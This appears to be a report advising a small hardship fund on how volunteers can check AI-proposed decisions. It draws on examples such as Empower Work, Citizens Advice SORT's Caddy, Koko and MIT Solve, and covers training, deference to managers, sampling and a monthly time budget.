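Empower Work, a US nonprofit that runs a free text line for people with trouble at work, is the best-documented example of volunteers checking an AI's output during their ordinary shifts. About 170 active volunteers answer the texts, according to OpenAI's *A nonprofit founder uses ChatGPT to help more workers in crisis* (2026). Without AI, each volunteer usually handles two conversations at once and tries to reply within three minutes, which leaves very little time for review.

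### How Empower Work's volunteers use AI

Empower Work's founder, Jaime-Alexis Fowler, and Taymar Quezada describe the organisation's AI assistant in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The assistant reads the live conversation, suggests replies and finds relevant material in a library the organisation has vetted. It also writes a summary when a session ends or one volunteer hands over to another. The volunteers, called peer counsellors, edit its output and decide what to send. People who text the line often ask whether they are talking to a human. Empower Work therefore kept AI in the background, although some donors preferred a chatbot that would counsel workers directly.

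A new counsellor who sees a single confident suggestion may paste it into the conversation without asking whether it fits. The assistant therefore offers a few possible replies, but not so many that counsellors struggle to choose. Early versions also let counsellors ask the AI anything in a chat box. The team removed it because it slowed replies, distracted counsellors and meant they might accidentally send a question for the AI to the person seeking help. The hardship fund could replace a chat box with two or three buttons, such as "Which documents are missing?". This would also prevent volunteers from asking leading questions that push the AI towards their own view.

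At first, Empower Work's trainee counsellors learned about the assistant only from a homework reading in the last week of their course, and fewer used it than the organisation expected. Surveys found that many didn't know about it, forgot it during shifts or weren't sure how to use it. Empower Work then moved the topic to the middle of the course, after trainees had learned the core counselling skills, and added live practice with supervisors. Use rose significantly, but the timing and the practice changed together, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

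A volunteer advisory council of counsellors tests changes to the assistant. Counsellors can also rate each output and leave comments. Every week, a staff member reads the feedback, rewrites the AI's instructions to address recurring complaints and asks the council to try the new version. The fund could give this job to two volunteers, who would bring repeated complaints to a monthly meeting.

Fowler and Quezada report that counsellors now take 41% less time to share resources and 60% less to write summaries. About 65% used the assistant at least once a shift after six months, and nearly all did after a year. These figures are self-reported, and they measure speed and use, not how many AI errors counsellors catch. Counsellors also now handle nearly three conversations at once, up from about two, and the figures don't show whether each person still gets as much attention. Empower Work's task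 differs from the fund's, because its counsellors don't refuse anybody money.

### A supervised tool and a withdrawn one

Citizens Advice SORT, an advice charity in Greater Manchester, built Caddy, a tool with a stricter review step. An adviser asks Caddy a question about a client's problem, and Caddy drafts an answer from trusted websites. A supervisor must approve the draft before the adviser can use it. *Caddy*, a page from the UK government's technology department (DSIT), reports that supervisors passed 80% of drafts without changes. The whole exchange took about four minutes, down from ten, according to Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*.

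The 80% is how often supervisors agreed with Caddy, though Stanford Legal Design Lab treats it as the share of correct answers. A supervisor who approved every answer would have produced 100%, even if some were wrong. DSIT also reports that advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to feel confident giving advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve clients' issues. The result on resolving issues matters more, because people can become more confident even when an AI is wrong.

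Supervisors became a bottleneck, and some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice SORT explains in SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) that people built the current version of Caddy over about 12 months, giving up roughly two days a week unpaid, with no direct funding. Other charities can use the code for free, but they would still need supervisors.

Koko, an online peer-support service for mental health, tested a similar arrangement in October 2022. Helpers could generate a draft with GPT-3, an early language model, then edit, send or reject it. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, they sent 30,000 AI-assisted messages. Co-founder Rob Morris said that recipients rated these more highly than messages people wrote alone, and that response times halved. Koko still ended the test within days because the exchanges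 "felt kind of sterile".

Morris announced the test on Twitter and seemed to imply that recipients hadn't known about the AI. He told Gizmodo that the sign-up process had explained it and that each message carried a note. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that users appeared to have had no advance notice. No ethics board had reviewed the test. Morris later wrote in Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) that the service's clinical advisory board would discuss guidelines for future work, including ethics approval.

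Koko did well on speed and ratings, yet its founders thought the AI had made the service worse. They may have been right, but they trusted their own impression over the ratings of the people they served. Other small tests also rely heavily on opinions. In *PeerCoPilot* (2025), all nine peer support workers who tried an AI assistant were willing to use it, but their willingness doesn't show how well they would catch its mistakes.

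### Finding an independent reader

The fund's two staff and six volunteers learned the rules from each other, so they probably share some misunderstandings. Other charities could supply an independent reader. Three hardship funds could meet for three hours every quarter, each bringing eight closed cases and its written rules. For the first two hours, a person from another fund would decide each case from the form without seeing the original decision. They would then discuss where the decisions differed. This would take one person from each fund about an hour a month.

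In a small town, an applicant may be recognisable even with their name removed, so the funds should serve different areas and agree in writing on how they'll protect the information. An outsider will sometimes misread a rule, but the mistake can show the fund what is missing from the rule.

A small charity may be able to borrow a review panel instead of creating one. In the nearest real example, Citizens Advice SORT took a tool called Caddy to an AI advisory panel of members of the public, whom Manchester Metropolitan University had already recruited and taught about the technology. The panel commented on Caddy's risks, ethics and features, but didn't review individual cases. Stanford Legal Design Lab doesn't identify any change that resulted from the comments, and there is no good evidence yet that shared panels improve decisions. Charities do seem interested in sharing. In *AMINA* (2026),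 a design study with immigrant nonprofits, one participant wanted the proposed AI assistant to be a hub for sharing resources between organisations.

Between meetings, someone at the fund can re-read a sample of decisions. MIT Solve, which runs annual competitions for solutions to social problems, describes such a check in *Did AI Get It Right?*. Its staff re-examined 80 applications that an AI had passed or failed, and disagreed with it on eight it had passed and two it had failed. On a second look, they decided that the AI had been right to fail one of those two. The fund's re-reader should look again before recording a disagreement as an AI error.

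MIT Solve staff also found that, in 53% of the applications that both they and the AI failed, they thought at least one of the AI's stated reasons was wrong. A fund that copied such reasons into its refusal letters would often give applicants a false explanation, even if the refusals were right.

### Deference to a founder or manager

In a small charity, the manager who chose the AI may also recruit the volunteers and write their references. A volunteer who thinks the AI is wrong may then feel that she is criticising the manager. The charity can reduce this pressure by having volunteers write down their verdicts before the manager comments, and by asking the manager to speak last in meetings. Someone else should re-read a sample of the manager's decisions. These steps take little time, but nobody seems to have tested them on teams that review AI.

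Empower Work made its assistant optional, so counsellors could show their dissatisfaction by not using it. The fund could do the same by letting any volunteer read forms without the AI's proposals. If two experienced volunteers choose to do so, the trustees should ask them why.

An expert trustee can help the board question the manager, but the board may then defer to the expert. Carefree's *AI used for charities panel talk* describes a charity with eight staff that recruited a trustee who works for a large AI company, because its existing trustees knew little about AI. The new trustee can explain how a tool works but may also have an interest in the tool's success, so another trustee should lead the review.

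Carefree has also shown that a small team can drop a bad tool quickly. It closed an early rule-based chatbot after two or three days because users hated it. The hardship fund can't count on such a clear signal, because most people it wrongly refuses won't complain.

### Turnover and training

Volunteers who come in only occasionally can forget how to use a tool. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, followed 61 caseworkers in six Los Angeles organisations for 14 weeks. About 65% used the chatbot, asking it an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use declined over time. The heaviest users worked at sites with active training, regular encouragement from the organisation and support from colleagues. *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), by Nava PBC, which built the chatbot, adds that some caseworkers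 needed it only once or twice a month and forgot it existed.

These results concern how often people use a tool, and people can use one often without checking it well. Remembering how to reject a proposal is more important for the fund's volunteers. A one-page guide beside the computer and a five-minute reminder at the start of each shift would probably be enough.

New volunteers also have to learn to judge applications without the AI, or the fund will gradually lose the skill it needs to find errors. Each new volunteer could decide 20 old forms without AI and compare the answers with those that two experienced people agreed on. At 15 minutes a form, this takes five hours. The volunteer would then sit with a colleague and practise using the AI on a set of proposals that includes some wrong ones. This follows Empower Work's order of teaching the basic skills before the AI. If three volunteers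 join each year, the old forms take them 15 hours in total, or a little over an hour a month.

When people leave, they take unwritten knowledge with them. A departing volunteer could spend their last half hour reading through the written rules and adding what is missing. The caseworkers in Los Angeles worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted to see when each answer was last updated, so the fund should date every rule. At least two people should know how to change the AI's instructions and how to switch it off.

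### Uneven skill

Trusting the longest-serving volunteers most may not be a good way to handle uneven skill. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 nonprofit caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about US food benefits. Some saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Years of experience were only weakly related to how many questions people got right. Chen and colleagues, who worked on the same project, conclude that such tools help newer staff in particular, but the weak relationship between experience and accuracy is a reason to be cautious about that claim.

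Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of questions correctly, and those with a nearly perfect chatbot answered about 76% correctly. On easy questions, which most people could answer alone, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two thirds, although only four questions in this comparison counted as easy. Caseworkers also couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its real accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

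This experiment is closer to the fund's work than the hospital and court studies, because the participants help people on low incomes with questions about eligibility. But they had no payslips to check and nobody to phone, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. The fund's volunteers may catch more errors if they use the original documents.

Once a year, all six volunteers could decide the same five old forms without AI, which would take each of them 75 minutes. If four volunteers get the question about a lodger's wages wrong, the fund needs to explain that rule better. Five forms are too few to rank the volunteers. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy advises organisations to match the reviewer to the decision. At the fund, a volunteer who understands self-employed accounts should read those applications, even if she is new.

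### A monthly time budget

Some volunteers can't give more hours, and others would agree to give more only because they find it hard to say no. The fund should ask each person once how much time they want to give, then plan within the total. The trustees should also decide in advance what to do with the time that AI saves. Otherwise, the fund may take on more cases, and volunteers will have no extra time to check them.

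Suppose a volunteer needs 15 minutes to read a form without AI, including the documents and a short note. Reading all 200 takes 50 hours. With AI, the month could look like this:

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read proposed refusals before seeing the AI's view | 50 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Check proposed approvals | 150 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Fully re-read some of those approvals | 20 | 12 more | 4 |
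| Meeting of three people | 1 | 60 for each person | 3 |
| Total | | | 27 |

The AI saves 23 hours. The fund can also partly hide the AI's recommendations by picking the 20 approvals at random and mixing them in with the 50 refusals. Volunteers read those 70 forms in full and spend three minutes on each of the other 130 approvals, so the total is still 27 hours.

If six of the 150 approvals are wrong, the sample of 20 will miss all six about 42% of the time, so the fund should pool three months of samples before drawing conclusions about the AI's accuracy.

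#### How firm the estimate is

All these times are assumptions, and the three-minute check is the most doubtful. The Caddy trial suggests that checking a draft is faster than researching an answer. But Gosciak and colleagues found that chatbot suggestions saved almost no time, with typical medians of 37 seconds a question with them and 38 without. The fund should time 20 real checks before it relies on the saving. If an unaided reading takes ten minutes, as in earlier examples, the work takes 33 hours without AI and 21 with it, so the saving falls to 12 hours.

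The budget also leaves out phone calls to applicants and second readings of escalated cases, which together take nearly 12 hours a month. The AI still saves 23 hours a month if the fund would do this work without it, but only about 11 if the fund does the work because of the AI.

Checking AI-drafted letters also takes time. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that advisers at the debt charity tested more than 500 such letters. Over 45% needed no changes, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. At that rate, light edits to a batch of 50 refusal letters would take up to 70 minutes. Someone would also have to read all 50 and spend longer editing about four of them.

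Smaller funds may save no time, because the sample and the meeting take seven hours however many people apply. If the AI proposes refusing a quarter of applicants, as it does here, using it saves time only above about 47 applications a month. A fund with 40 would spend 11 hours with AI and 10 without it.

AI may still be useful to a small funder as a source of information. *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how Stanford Impact Labs, which gets more than 70 proposals a year, ran AI alongside its usual process and showed the AI's reports to key decision-makers before they settled the final shortlist. The reports included points that reviewers had missed. The AI cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual process, but the organisation will save less than the difference because it intends to keep human review of every proposal.

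### What to cut first and when to stop

In a month when two volunteers are ill, the fund should first cut back the three-minute checks on approvals. They are the most superficial part of the review, and a wrong approval usually does less harm than a wrong refusal. A spreadsheet could compare every applicant's income with the limit, while volunteers check only approvals for more than £150 or with an income close to the limit. If those make up half of all approvals, the fund saves almost four hours. It would then have to stop telling applicants that a person decides every case.

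The fund could next hold the meeting every other month, then reduce the sample of fully re-read approvals from 20 to 10. It shouldn't stop sampling completely, because it would then have no regular way to find wrong approvals.

However few staff it has, a small organisation should always have someone read refused cases in full. Science|Business reports that La Caixa Foundation, a large Spanish research funder, used AI to screen out applications to one of its calls but had two people check every rejection. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of another news report, the AI flagged 122 of 714 applications and the reviewers reinstated 46 of them. The reviewers therefore disagreed with more than a third of the AI's rejections, though reinstated proposals only went on to the next stage, and the AI may have been right that many would fail.

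If volunteers have only ten hours for refusals, they can read 40 properly and leave ten until the following month. The delay is bad for those ten applicants, but a refusal no volunteer has read could be worse. If the queue keeps growing, the fund should close to new applications for a week instead of asking volunteers to read faster.

Some errors should suspend the AI, and the fund should also stop using it if it no longer saves enough time. With 200 applications, the monthly total is 17 hours plus 0.2 hours for every proposed refusal. The total reaches 40 hours at 115 proposed refusals, and at 165 the AI saves no time. The trustees could agree to stop if the total passes 40 hours two months in a row. They should also find out why proposed refusals have risen, because the AI may have started to misread something.

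The fund should also pause the AI if resignations leave nobody who has learned to decide applications without it. The remaining volunteers could then read forms with an experienced person from a neighbouring fund, and take fewer applications until they can judge the AI's proposals for themselves.
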